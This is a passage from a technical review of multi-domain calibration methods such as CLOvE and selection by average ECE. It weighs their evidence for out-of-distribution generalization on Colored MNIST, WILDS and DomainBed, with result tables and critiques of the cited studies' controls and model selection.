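| Digit, wrong 5% of the time | Colour, 10% and 20% | 90% | Exact invariant classifier hard to reach with CLOvE |

CLOvE clearly won in the first setting, where theory predicts that IRMv1 will fail. The Two-Bit formulas give a test cross-entropy of 0.20 for the best invariant classifier and 0.52 for the spurious solution of IRMv1. The IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to that of the spurious solution, while the corresponding CLOvE network came very close to the best invariant classifier. As before, the two ideal solutions make identical decisions, so the result is evidence that CLOvE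 gives better probabilities, but not that it is more accurate.

The second setting is the standard version. IRMv1 produced more good networks than CLOvE here, which Wald and colleagues attribute to the hyperparameter ranges, which they had not carefully tuned for CLOvE. That is plausible, but CLOvE also had the advantage of training for 5,001 updates, compared with 500 for the other methods.

The third case is closer to the problems that motivated the research, where the useful feature is hard to read and the spurious one is easy. A small network misreads some digits, and Wald and colleagues explain that this error is close in size to the 5% label noise. This error may also weaken the evidence against IRMv1. If misreadings acted exactly like extra label noise, misreading 3% of digits would raise $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.077, a level at which the spurious solution disappears. CLOvE's clearest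 advantage therefore came after the experimenters had made the easy feature the stable one.

### Independent tests on Colored MNIST

Two other teams included CLOvE in larger comparisons, with less favourable results. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained networks both from random weights and after a period of ordinary training. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) tested the standard version and a version with only 10% label noise, which has the same error rates as Kamath and colleagues' example of failure. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environment.

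| Method | Zhang and colleagues, random start | Zhang and colleagues, after ordinary training | *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning*, standard | *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning*, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.3 | 27.3 | 17.1 | 73.1 |
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 75.7 |
| Training without colour | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 86.6 |

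CLOvE does far better than ordinary training on the standard version but trails IRMv1 in all four columns. The difference in the last column means little, because CLOvE's accuracy there varied by 10.6 points between runs. CLOvE also beat IRMv1, 65.8% to 59.8%, in one variant of the standard version, where the 2023 paper froze the features from ordinary training and retrained only the part of the model above them.

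The results for the version with 10% noise do not contradict the theory. That version is a failure case for IRMv1 under squared loss, where a spurious solution exists at that noise level. With logistic loss, the spurious solution exists only when noise is below 7.7%, and even then it does not change the decisions, so an accuracy table is a poor test of CLOvE's theoretical advantage.

The constant classifier probably contributes to the weak results from random weights. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so it is already close to a point where the CLOvE penalty is zero, and a heavy penalty can make it harder for training to move it away. For IRMv1, *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning* proves a related result in a simplified model, where a heavy penalty from the start prevents the network from learning either kind of feature.

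Zhang and colleagues also started networks from the correct solution, using weights trained on images without colour. They then applied six methods, including CLOvE, at the largest penalty weight they considered, and accuracy in the test environment still declined. They suggest that the penalties may have spurious solutions or may be too weak to enforce their constraints. For CLOvE, the first explanation does not fit the Two-Bit analysis, in which the only remaining solutions are to predict from the stable bit or to predict a constant. The networks may also have memorized the training images.

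They also built a version in which the digit predicts the label better than the colour does. Even with a frozen set of richer features, CLOvE scored 71.9%, barely above ordinary training at 71.7%, while IRMv1 reached 80.3%.

Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies by choosing the penalty weight and the length of pretraining according to test accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes selection on data from the test environment as standard for this dataset. Accuracy can be much lower without such data. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), which selected networks by their accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, ordinary training and three methods designed for new environments all scored between 10.0% and 10.6%. None of the four was a calibration method, but choosing CLOvE's penalty weight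 presents the same difficulty.

Kamath and colleagues avoided selecting on test data by reporting the whole spread of results from 100 random hyperparameter settings. On the standard version, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training across the spread. But the network selected by its performance in the training environments had a higher test loss than a constant output.

### A student's test on Gaussian data

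*Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, is a small independent test of the two simplest proposals of Wald and colleagues: naive calibration (isotonic regression on pooled data) and choosing models by their average ECE. Liu used problems with more spurious features and training environments than Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature and two training environments. Liu drew the spurious features from the Gaussian model of Theorem 1, with random means and covariances for each environment, and generated the stable features with a standard software routine.

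The first experiment used 200 datasets, each with four training environments, four unseen ones and 6,000 examples per environment. Every example had four stable and four spurious features. Liu trained seven kinds of classifier and measured how much naive calibration changed their accuracy in the unseen environments.

| Classifier | Average change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.041 |
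| Linear support vector machine | 0.021 | 0.014 to 0.031 |
| Neural network | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.019 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |
| Decision tree | 0.009 | −0.001 to 0.021 |
| AdaBoost | 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.001 | −0.004 to 0.005 |

The changes for random forests, decision trees and naive Bayes are not statistically significant. The first two have larger average gains than AdaBoost, whose gain is significant, but their intervals are wider. The averages support Liu's conclusion that naive calibration at least does no harm, but accuracy could still have fallen on many of the 200 datasets.

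The thesis also reports gains in AUC, including 0.038 for logistic regression. This is odd, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases and can change AUC only by creating ties. For every classifier, the change in AUC is within 0.006 of the change in accuracy. This pattern would appear if Liu had computed AUC from the predicted classes instead of the scores. If so, the AUC results add no evidence beyond the accuracy results.

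In the second experiment, Liu increased the number of training environments from one to ten and tested on five unseen ones. Accuracy, averaged over ten datasets, rose with the number of environments, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.92 for six classifiers and 0.37 for AdaBoost. As a control, Liu added the same amount of data from a single environment. The correlation was then −0.94 for logistic regression and −0.88 for neural networks, so more data from one environment made these classifiers less accurate on the unseen ones.

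This supports the general idea that variety matters more than volume, but is weak evidence about calibration. Liu calibrated all the classifiers, so there is no uncalibrated group for comparison, and ordinary training would probably benefit from varied data too. Each correlation summarizes only ten averages and does not show how large the gain was. With four spurious features, Theorem 1 requires at least nine environments, while a simple count of equations suggests six. A correlation cannot show whether accuracy jumped at either number.

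The third experiment compared average ECE in the training environments with ordinary validation accuracy as a guide to accuracy elsewhere. Liu trained 400 small neural networks on each of three datasets, varying only their random starting weights:

| Dataset | Training environments | Spurious features | Correlation of ECE with OOD accuracy | Correlation of validation accuracy with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
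| A | 7 | 4 | −0.84 | 0.37 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −0.64 | 0.37 |
| C | 10 | 7 | −0.70 | 0.31 |

Networks with lower ECE tended to do better in unseen environments, and the relation remained after Liu adjusted for validation accuracy, with correlations of −0.82, −0.56 and −0.71. Wald and colleagues also found a negative correlation, −0.92, on Colored MNIST.

This is the most useful result in the thesis, but the 1,200 networks cover only three test problems, because each set of 400 was trained on one dataset. The first hidden layer of each network had only two neurons, and some networks may have trained badly, which could both raise ECE and lower accuracy. Liu also does not report the accuracy of the networks each criterion would have selected, which someone choosing a model needs to know.

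## Experiments on real-world benchmarks

In real data, nobody knows in advance which features are stable, so we can judge a method only by how well it does on data from other domains. The main tests of multi-domain calibration use WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled in 2020 from real applications where training and test data differ. Wald and colleagues reported large gains on WILDS, but the cause is less clear because the calibrated models also learned from data that the original models had not used.

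### Four datasets from WILDS

| Dataset | Task | Environments | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue | Hospitals | 335,996 images from four hospitals | 60,000 from the same four | 85,054 from a fifth |
| FMoW | Sort satellite images into 62 types of building and land use | World regions | 76,863 images from 2002–2013 | 11,483 from the same years, 19,915 from 2013–2016 | 22,108 from 2016–2018 |
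| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Eight demographic groups that comments mention | 269,038 comments | 45,180 | 133,782 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries | 10,000 images from 13 African countries | 1,000 from the same countries, 4,000 from five others | 4,000 from five more |

Only Camelyon17 and PovertyMap test a model in places that supplied no training data. In FMoW the years are new, but all five regions also appear in the training data. CivilComments has no new environment, because its articles are split at random among the training, validation and test sets. The aim there is to do well on comments about every demographic group. CLOvE, which penalizes miscalibration in each environment, does not apply to PovertyMap because its outcome is a continuous number. CLOvE's only WILDS test in an entirely new place is therefore on one hospital in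 Camelyon17, which was selected because its images look the most distinctive.

### Results by starting algorithm

Wald and colleagues first trained networks with ERM (ordinary training), IRM and a third algorithm that depended on the dataset. On CivilComments they used GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst environment. On the other datasets they used DeepCORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features. They then applied naive calibration (isotonic regression on pooled data), robust calibration (the version that minimizes the worst environment's error) and CLOvE. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over four random seeds.

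| Dataset and measure | Starting algorithm | Original | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | ERM | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 3.5 | 44.2 ± 1.8 |
| | DeepCORAL | 31.7 ± 1.0 | 31.8 ± 1.0 | 33.9 ± 1.6 | 40.1 ± 0.9 |
| | IRM | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 1.4 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | ERM | 66.7 ± 14.4 | 71.2 ± 8.9 | 71.2 ± 8.6 | 75.8 ± 4.9 |
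| | DeepCORAL | 72.4 ± 4.4 | 76.0 ± 5.4 | 76.8 ± 6.5 | 80.0 ± 3.9 |
| | IRM | 70.9 ± 6.8 | 73.3 ± 6.6 | 73.4 ± 6.9 | 74.0 ± 6.1 |
| CivilComments, accuracy over groups (%) | ERM | 63.7 ± 2.6 | 77.0 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.8 | 80.4 ± 0.7 |
| | GroupDRO | 71.7 ± 0.7 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |
| | IRM | 40.6 ± 16 | 69.0 ± 1.3 | 68.9 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 2.0 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | ERM | 0.832 ± 0.011 | 0.827 ± 0.014 | 0.834 ± 0.006 | – |
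| | DeepCORAL | 0.832 ± 0.011 | 0.835 ± 0.009 | 0.837 ± 0.012 | – |
| | IRM | 0.735 ± 0.117 | 0.812 ± 0.016 | 0.815 ± 0.015 | – |

Starting from ERM, CLOvE gained 11.5 points on FMoW and 16.7 on CivilComments, far more than the variation between seeds. The 9.1-point gain on Camelyon17 is less certain because accuracy across the four ERM networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points. CLOvE started from those same four networks, so the gain may have varied less across networks than accuracy did, but Wald and colleagues do not report the gain for each network. Starting from IRM, CLOvE gained only 3.1 points on Camelyon17.

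On PovertyMap, robust calibration moved ERM's correlation from 0.832 to 0.834, which is well within the noise. The larger gain for IRM came with a sharp drop in the variation between seeds, so the remapping probably repaired one or two bad runs. Correlation is also a poor measure of calibration, because doubling all of a model's wealth estimates would leave it badly miscalibrated without changing the correlation.

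It is unclear whether the CivilComments figures measure worst-case performance, as stated in the paper's text, or average group accuracy, as stated in the table's caption. The difference matters because an average over groups can rise while the worst group gains nothing. The text also gives an average improvement of 21.5%, but the average gain in the table is 17.7 points for CLOvE and less for the other two methods.

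### What could have caused the gains

Naive calibration ignores the environments, and with two classes it can only move the decision threshold. Even so, it achieved 4.6 of the 9.1 points that CLOvE gained over ERM on Camelyon17, and 13.3 of the 16.7 on CivilComments. For the IRM networks on CivilComments, it did slightly better than CLOvE. A better threshold therefore explains much of the improvement on these two datasets, without the theory of multi-domain calibration.

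The paper's cleanest test of that theory compares robust and naive calibration, which differ only in whether they treat the environments separately. Robust calibration was ahead by 2.1 to 4.1 points on FMoW and by about 2 points in two of the three CivilComments comparisons. Its lead was at most 0.8 points on Camelyon17 and at most 0.007 on PovertyMap. So treating environments separately helped when the test data came from familiar regions or groups, but made almost no difference at a new hospital or in new countries. The measure used on FMoW favours robust calibration, since a method that minimizes the worst environment's error should do well on worst-region accuracy.

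CLOvE changed more than the calibration, because it also trained new top layers on validation data that the original network was not trained on. This added about 18% to the labelled data for Camelyon17 and 17% for CivilComments. For FMoW, Wald and colleagues list two validation sets without saying which one CLOvE used. If CLOvE used the later one, it also had the advantage of images taken closer in time to the test images.

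Wald and colleagues also changed the data splits. The standard version of Camelyon17 uses three hospitals for training and a fourth for validation. CLOvE needs held-out data from several environments, so they drew both training and validation images from all four. This makes the results hard to compare with those of other papers, but it does not favour CLOvE over the other methods in the table, since the original networks also trained on four hospitals.

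The ordinary loss term in CLOvE's training objective could also have contributed. It sums the average loss of each environment, so a region with few images counts as much as one with many, whereas large regions dominate in pooled training. Retraining the top layers with this term alone, without the calibration penalty, might raise worst-region accuracy.

Training the same new layers on the same validation data with the penalty weight $\lambda$ set to zero would settle much of this, but Wald and colleagues report no such control. They also do not say which $\lambda$ they used on WILDS or how they chose it.

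*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reproduces older results for classifier retraining, which give a rough idea of what retraining can do by itself. The method keeps a network's features and fits a new top layer to data in which every class is equally common. On five image benchmarks with many rare classes, its average accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below ERM to 6.3 points above, and its accuracy in the worst domain from 2.2 below to 3.2 above. Retraining could therefore plausibly explain several points of CLOvE's gains. The 11.5-point gain on FMoW would be a lot for retraining alone, but CLOvE's new layers were also trained on new data, which classifier retraining does not use.

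### CLOvE and MC-PseudoLabel on income and poverty data

Wu and colleagues compared eleven methods, including CLOvE, on two datasets with numerical outcomes. In ACSIncome, models predict personal income from US census data. The environments are occupations with similar average incomes, and models are tested on new occupations. In their version of PovertyMap, the environments are urban and rural areas, and models are tested on new countries. The score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations, which is stricter than the overall correlation Wald and colleagues used.

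Wu and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and selected the best setting by three criteria: average performance on held-out data from the training environments, performance in the worst training environment, and performance on data from the target. The third criterion can't be used without target data.

| Method | ACSIncome error: average | Worst | Target | PovertyMap correlation: average | Worst | Target |
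|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.454 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 | 0.425 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

On PovertyMap, CLOvE tied for the best result when its settings were chosen using target data, but did worse than ERM otherwise. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty weight $\lambda$, whose best value depends on how the target differs from the training environments, which cannot be learned from training data. An additional experiment on simulated data supports this explanation. As the penalty weight grew, the error of most penalty methods first fell and then rose, and the best weight varied by method.

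The evidence for a drop on PovertyMap is weak, though. CLOvE's correlation of 0.42 has a reported error of ±0.13, partly because some of the five sets of test countries are harder than others. There was almost no drop on ACSIncome, where ERM depended far more on target data than CLOvE did. CLOvE's error was 0.032 lower than ERM's without target data, but the two were practically equal when target data were available.

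MC-PseudoLabel, the multicalibration method that repeatedly retrains a model on corrected labels, has no penalty weight. On ACSIncome it was clearly the best of the eleven methods, and it closed 38% of the gap between ERM and a network trained on the target, which had an error of 0.332. On PovertyMap its lead over ERM was only 0.02, with reported uncertainties of 0.06 to 0.07. A third test, on the power consumption of ships, used training data without environment labels. MC-PseudoLabel had an error of 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the two next-best methods. The reported uncertainties were about 0.2, so only the difference from ERM is suggestive.

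Wu and colleagues do not explain how they adapted CLOvE to numerical outcomes, which Wald and colleagues considered outside its scope. The obvious way is to replace the gap between correctness and confidence with the gap between the outcome $Y$ and the prediction $f(X)$:

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(Y_i-f(X_i))(Y_j-f(X_j))\,k(f(X_i),f(X_j)).$$

This would test whether predictions are right on average at each level. If Wu and colleagues did something else, their results may be weak evidence about CLOvE as published.

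### Keeping confidence accurate in new environments

A more modest use of multi-domain calibration is to keep a classifier's confidence accurate in a new environment even if its accuracy falls there. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this on images in different styles, such as clip art, paintings and photographs. They trained a classifier on one or two styles, calibrated it on two or three others, and measured its expected calibration error (ECE) on a style used in neither step. They repeated this for all 12 splits of the styles in the Office-Home dataset and all 60 in the larger DomainNet dataset.

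All their methods use temperature scaling, which leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged. The simplest version fits one temperature to the pooled calibration data. Another clusters the calibration images by feature similarity, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster.

| Data used for calibration | Office-Home, ECE (%) | DomainNet, ECE (%) |
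|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| The training styles | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Other styles, one temperature | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Other styles, one temperature per cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| The target style | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Calibrating on the training styles either did not help or made things worse. On both datasets, calibrating on other styles removed more than half of the excess error relative to calibrating on the target itself. This improvement evidently came from the variety of styles. Extra data is an unlikely explanation, because fitting a single temperature takes few examples. Pooled calibration gave most of the benefit, so the result does not show that calibration must hold in each environment separately, as *Robust Calibration with Multidomain Temperature Scaling* requires.

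The approach can also worsen calibration. For realistic photographs, the single temperature raised the ECE from 4.9% to 7.5% on Office-Home and from 11.8% to 13.4% on DomainNet. Photographs are at one end of the range from drawings to realistic images, so the other styles resemble them less. Gong and colleagues' theory predicts this, since its error bound grows as the overlap between calibration and target data shrinks. The theory also assumes covariate shift, which excludes spurious features like the technician's mark.

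### Invariance methods against ordinary training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks with common rules for training and choosing hyperparameters. The main finding was that ERM can outperform most earlier methods and is easier to tune, as Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) recount in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. After that, showing that a new method worked required beating a carefully tuned ERM.

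IRM has not outperformed ERM on these benchmarks. In the results collected by Yeom and colleagues, a ResNet-50 network averages 68.9% over four DomainBed datasets with ERM, 68.5% with IRM and 69.0% with VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics, does a little better at 70.3%. These figures come from earlier papers, but more recent assessments agree with them. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx perform poorly on real datasets, and *Moment Alignment* concludes from later research that IRM and its variants improve on ERM only if the test domains are similar enough to the training domains. IRM also added little to ERM in a 2021 case study of language inference cited in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026).

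IRM does worse still when class frequencies differ between domains. On all five benchmarks with rare classes in Yeom and colleagues' paper, its accuracy in the worst domain is 0.6 to 3.1 points below ERM's. This may be because even a good feature violates the IRM condition when prevalence changes, as in the laboratory test discussed earlier. Yeom and colleagues' method instead makes the features of images with the same label more similar across domains. Adding only this step to ERM raised average accuracy on one DomainBed dataset from 77.5% to 79.6%. The full method, which also simulates new domains during training, reached 81.0%.

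Invariance methods sometimes win. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but the method that trains features to make their domain hard to identify beat ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that a combination of IRM and a penalty on differences in loss won on 17 of 21 measures and had the highest AUC of any method compared. The paper describes this result as atypical for invariance methods. The result also came after a search over 40 pairs of penalty weights, and one variant of the method collapsed, with a false positive rate of 100% throughout training.

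Large pretrained models have changed the comparison. Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned OpenCLIP on five DomainBed datasets, starting from a model pretrained on about 400 million captioned web images. They also divided the test images by how closely the pretrained model already associated each one with its correct label.

| Method | All images (%) | Strong association (%) | Weak association (%) |
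|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO, which keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood, which keeps weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning with either ERM or CORAL made the model worse, and aligning features gave no advantage. The successful methods protected the model's knowledge from pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method without tuning them, so a well-tuned ERM might have done better. Still, the weak results in the last column suggest that even the best methods mostly preserve that knowledge and learn few new features that generalize.

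High scores from such models are also hard to interpret, because the pretraining data may already include images like those in the test. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), this leakage often compromises the tests. Some benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on top of a large pretrained model averaged 98.6% on PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets. That classifier receives a description of each image's domain, the opposite of the invariance approach, but the extra information made little difference with the largest models.

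The WILDS datasets leave more room for improvement. On Camelyon17, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports average and worst accuracies of 88.7% and 68.3% for ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50. A contrastive learning method raised these to 96.7% and 90.9%. The gain in worst accuracy is larger than the one CLOvE achieved on its version of the dataset.

On FMoW, *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 43.8% and 45.9% for CORAL at two penalty weights, using a large pretrained vision model and unlabelled images from the target. CLOvE reached 44.2% in 2021 with a much older network and no target images, so its result remains respectable, whatever its cause. Choosing the penalty weight also remains a problem. On a dataset of wildlife photographs, raising CORAL's weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms,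 from 38.5 to 24.6. Neither *Who Needs Labels?* nor Teterwak and colleagues tested IRM or CLOvE, so it is unknown whether a calibration penalty would improve a large pretrained model.

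## Calibration as a predictor of accuracy in new environments

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and have to choose one before they have labels from the new environment. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete without a rule for this choice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that they also observed most of the gains of such methods on Colored MNIST vanish when the test environment is not used for selection. Wald and colleagues propose choosing the classifier by its calibration, which requires only held-out data from the training environments and no change to training.

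### Selection by average ECE

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Recalibrate every candidate with isotonic regression or another post-processing method.
2. Discard candidates whose accuracy on held-out data from the training environments is below a chosen threshold.
3. Compute the expected calibration error (ECE) of each remaining candidate separately in every training environment, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

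Wald and colleagues call the first step crucial, because a badly miscalibrated model can become well calibrated after post-processing. The example of the shadow and the technician's mark at hospitals A and B shows what could go wrong without this step. Suppose one network follows the shadow but is overconfident, at 0.95 for every patient, and another follows the mark with a confidence of 0.80.

| Network | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Average ECE before recalibration | Average ECE after |
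|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shadow | 75% | 75% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Follows the mark | 90% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always outputs 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Before recalibration, the network that relies on the mark has a lower ECE than the one that relies on the shadow. Recalibration removes the errors that are the same at every hospital and leaves those that differ between hospitals, which indicate a spurious feature.

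The last row shows why the rule needs an accuracy threshold. Without a threshold, the constant network ties with the network that follows the shadow. But a threshold above 75% would exclude the shadow and leave only the mark, which is 80% accurate on average. The right threshold here is between 50% and 75%, but a user can't work this out without already knowing how accurate the stable features can be. The rule also can't detect a network that is calibrated at both hospitals because the X-rays reveal which hospital they came from.

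### Results on Colored MNIST and Camelyon17

Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ordinary training, IRMv1 and CLOvE. Across all 300, the correlation with accuracy in the test environment was −0.92 for average ECE and −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

I would not read too much into the size of that difference.

The coefficient measures linear association, and the IRMv1 penalty is a squared gradient, so a few very large values can weaken its correlation. A rank correlation would be a fairer comparison. The mix of networks can also affect the result. CLOvE directly reduces miscalibration in each environment, and if its networks have low ECE and high test accuracy while ordinarily trained networks have high ECE and low accuracy, the difference between methods is enough to produce a strong correlation. Wald and colleagues write that the relation holds in every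 training regime, but they give one coefficient for the whole pool. This is somewhat less of a concern because the Delft thesis also found a clear negative correlation among networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Wald and colleagues then applied the selection rule to the same kind of pool, on the standard version of the dataset. The network with the best validation accuracy had 85.4% accuracy in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. Choosing by average ECE, with a threshold below 75%, gave a network with 65.0% test accuracy. With thresholds above 75%, test accuracy dropped sharply toward that of ordinary training. The experimenters knew that 75% was the critical value because they had flipped a quarter of the labels themselves, but a hospital would not know the critical value for its own data.

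It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from ECE. On Colored MNIST, using the colour raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy, so many selection rules that allow lower training accuracy would find better networks. Wald and colleagues also ran the same procedure with the IRMv1 penalty in place of ECE. On the standard version of the dataset, the two criteria gave comparable results except at high thresholds, where the remaining candidates came from ordinary training and the IRMv1 penalty failed to rank them by test accuracy. ECE selected a better network than the IRMv1 penalty when the digit gave the wrong label only 5% of the time, which is the known failure case for IRMv1.

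On Camelyon17, networks with lower average ECE at the four training hospitals tended to have higher accuracy at the fifth. When a calibration method didn't raise accuracy, it often hadn't lowered ECE much either, most visibly for the networks trained with IRM.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the plot includes the same networks before and after calibration. Isotonic regression lowers ECE and also moves the decision threshold, and CLOvE adds layers and training data. Either procedure could improve both measures without the lower ECE causing the higher accuracy. Still, Camelyon17 is a sensible place to look for an alternative to validation accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data closely tracks accuracy on new data for many datasets, including FMoW, but less closely for Camelyon17.

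### Variance of ECE as a measure of invariance

Yoshida and Naganuma used calibration to compare training methods. An invariant predictor can be miscalibrated, but any miscalibration must be the same in every environment. They therefore measured how far a predictor is from invariance by the variance of its expected calibration error (ECE) across environments.

They compared ordinary training (ERM), IRMv1 and four other approximations of IRM. IB-IRM (information bottleneck) adds a penalty on the variance of the network's features. BIRM allows for uncertainty in the network's weights, IRM Game averages classifiers fitted to separate environments, and PAIR balances the ordinary loss against two invariance penalties. The four datasets were Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by different angles), PACS (images in four styles) and VLCS (photographs from four collections). The table covers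 the last three datasets and gives variances in squared percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy in test environments (%) | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average ECE variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| BIRM | 75.0 | 1.9 | 45.8 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
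| PAIR | 75.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 33.5 | 17.0 |

IRMv1 was less consistent than ERM on all three datasets, although its purpose is invariance. Most of the difference in the averages comes from VLCS. Yoshida and Naganuma favour IB-IRM and describe its average variance as the smallest, but IRM Game's is slightly lower. When every bin holds the same number of predictions, IB-IRM comes first, at 8.9 against 10.1, so the order of the top two depends on the binning. The results also vary a lot between runs. On PACS, ERM's variance of 19.9 has a reported error of ±17.4.

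The table cannot show whether consistent calibration predicts accuracy, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early, at thresholds they chose to make the methods' test accuracies similar. The accuracies still differ slightly, and IRMv1 has both the highest accuracy and the least consistent calibration.

On Colored MNIST, Yoshida and Naganuma plotted ECE in the training environments against ECE in the test environment. IRMv1, IB-IRM, BIRM and PAIR had similar, fairly low ECE in both, while ERM and IRM Game were much worse calibrated in the test environment. Colored MNIST is the only one of the four datasets built around a feature whose relation to the label changes, so IRM Game's low variance on the others is poor evidence that it ignores spurious features. They chose hyperparameters for Colored MNIST by test accuracy.

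### Why equal ECE does not imply invariance

The network that follows the mark has a confidence of 0.80 at both hospitals, but its accuracy is 90% at A and 70% at B. Its ECE is 0.10 at each hospital, so the variance in ECE between them is zero, even though the network relies entirely on a spurious feature.

This happens whenever a classifier is calibrated on pooled data from two equally large environments. Any excess of correct predictions at a given confidence in one environment must match a shortfall in the other, so the absolute gaps, and therefore the ECE, are the same in both, whatever features the classifier uses. Average ECE works better here because it distinguishes the two features, at 0.10 for the mark and zero for the shadow.

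Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this example by assuming that networks are overconfident everywhere. That assumption is not enough. Suppose half the predictions at each of two hospitals have confidence 0.7 and half have confidence 0.9:

| Hospital | Accuracy at confidence 0.7 | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 0.10 |

Confidence is never below accuracy, and the ECEs are equal, but the same score corresponds to different accuracies at the two hospitals.

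Conversely, ECE can differ between environments even when the accuracy at each confidence level is the same, because ECE also depends on how often each level occurs. Suppose that at both hospitals, predictions with confidence 0.6 are correct 60% of the time and those with confidence 0.9 are correct 80% of the time. If 10% of predictions have confidence 0.9 at one hospital and 90% do at the other, the ECE is 0.01 at the first and 0.09 at the second.

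Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. PACS has 9,991 images in four styles, so a held-out fifth contains about 500 per style. If 50 of those fall in a bin with confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy of a perfectly calibrated network will differ from 80% by about 4.5 points on average. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so they do not cancel between bins.

Yoshida and Naganuma also report that ECE is rarely equal in training and test environments unless it is low in both. They conclude that, in practice, invariance and calibration across environments are equivalent. A simpler explanation for this pattern is that networks tend to be well calibrated on the kind of data they were trained on. In one experiment with digits, Dong and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.5% in the source environments and 16.2% in the target. When ECE is already low in training, test ECE can equal it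 only by being low too.

Finally, their variance includes the test environment, so it can describe a method after the fact but can't be used to choose a model for a hospital that has supplied no labels.

### Comparisons across many models

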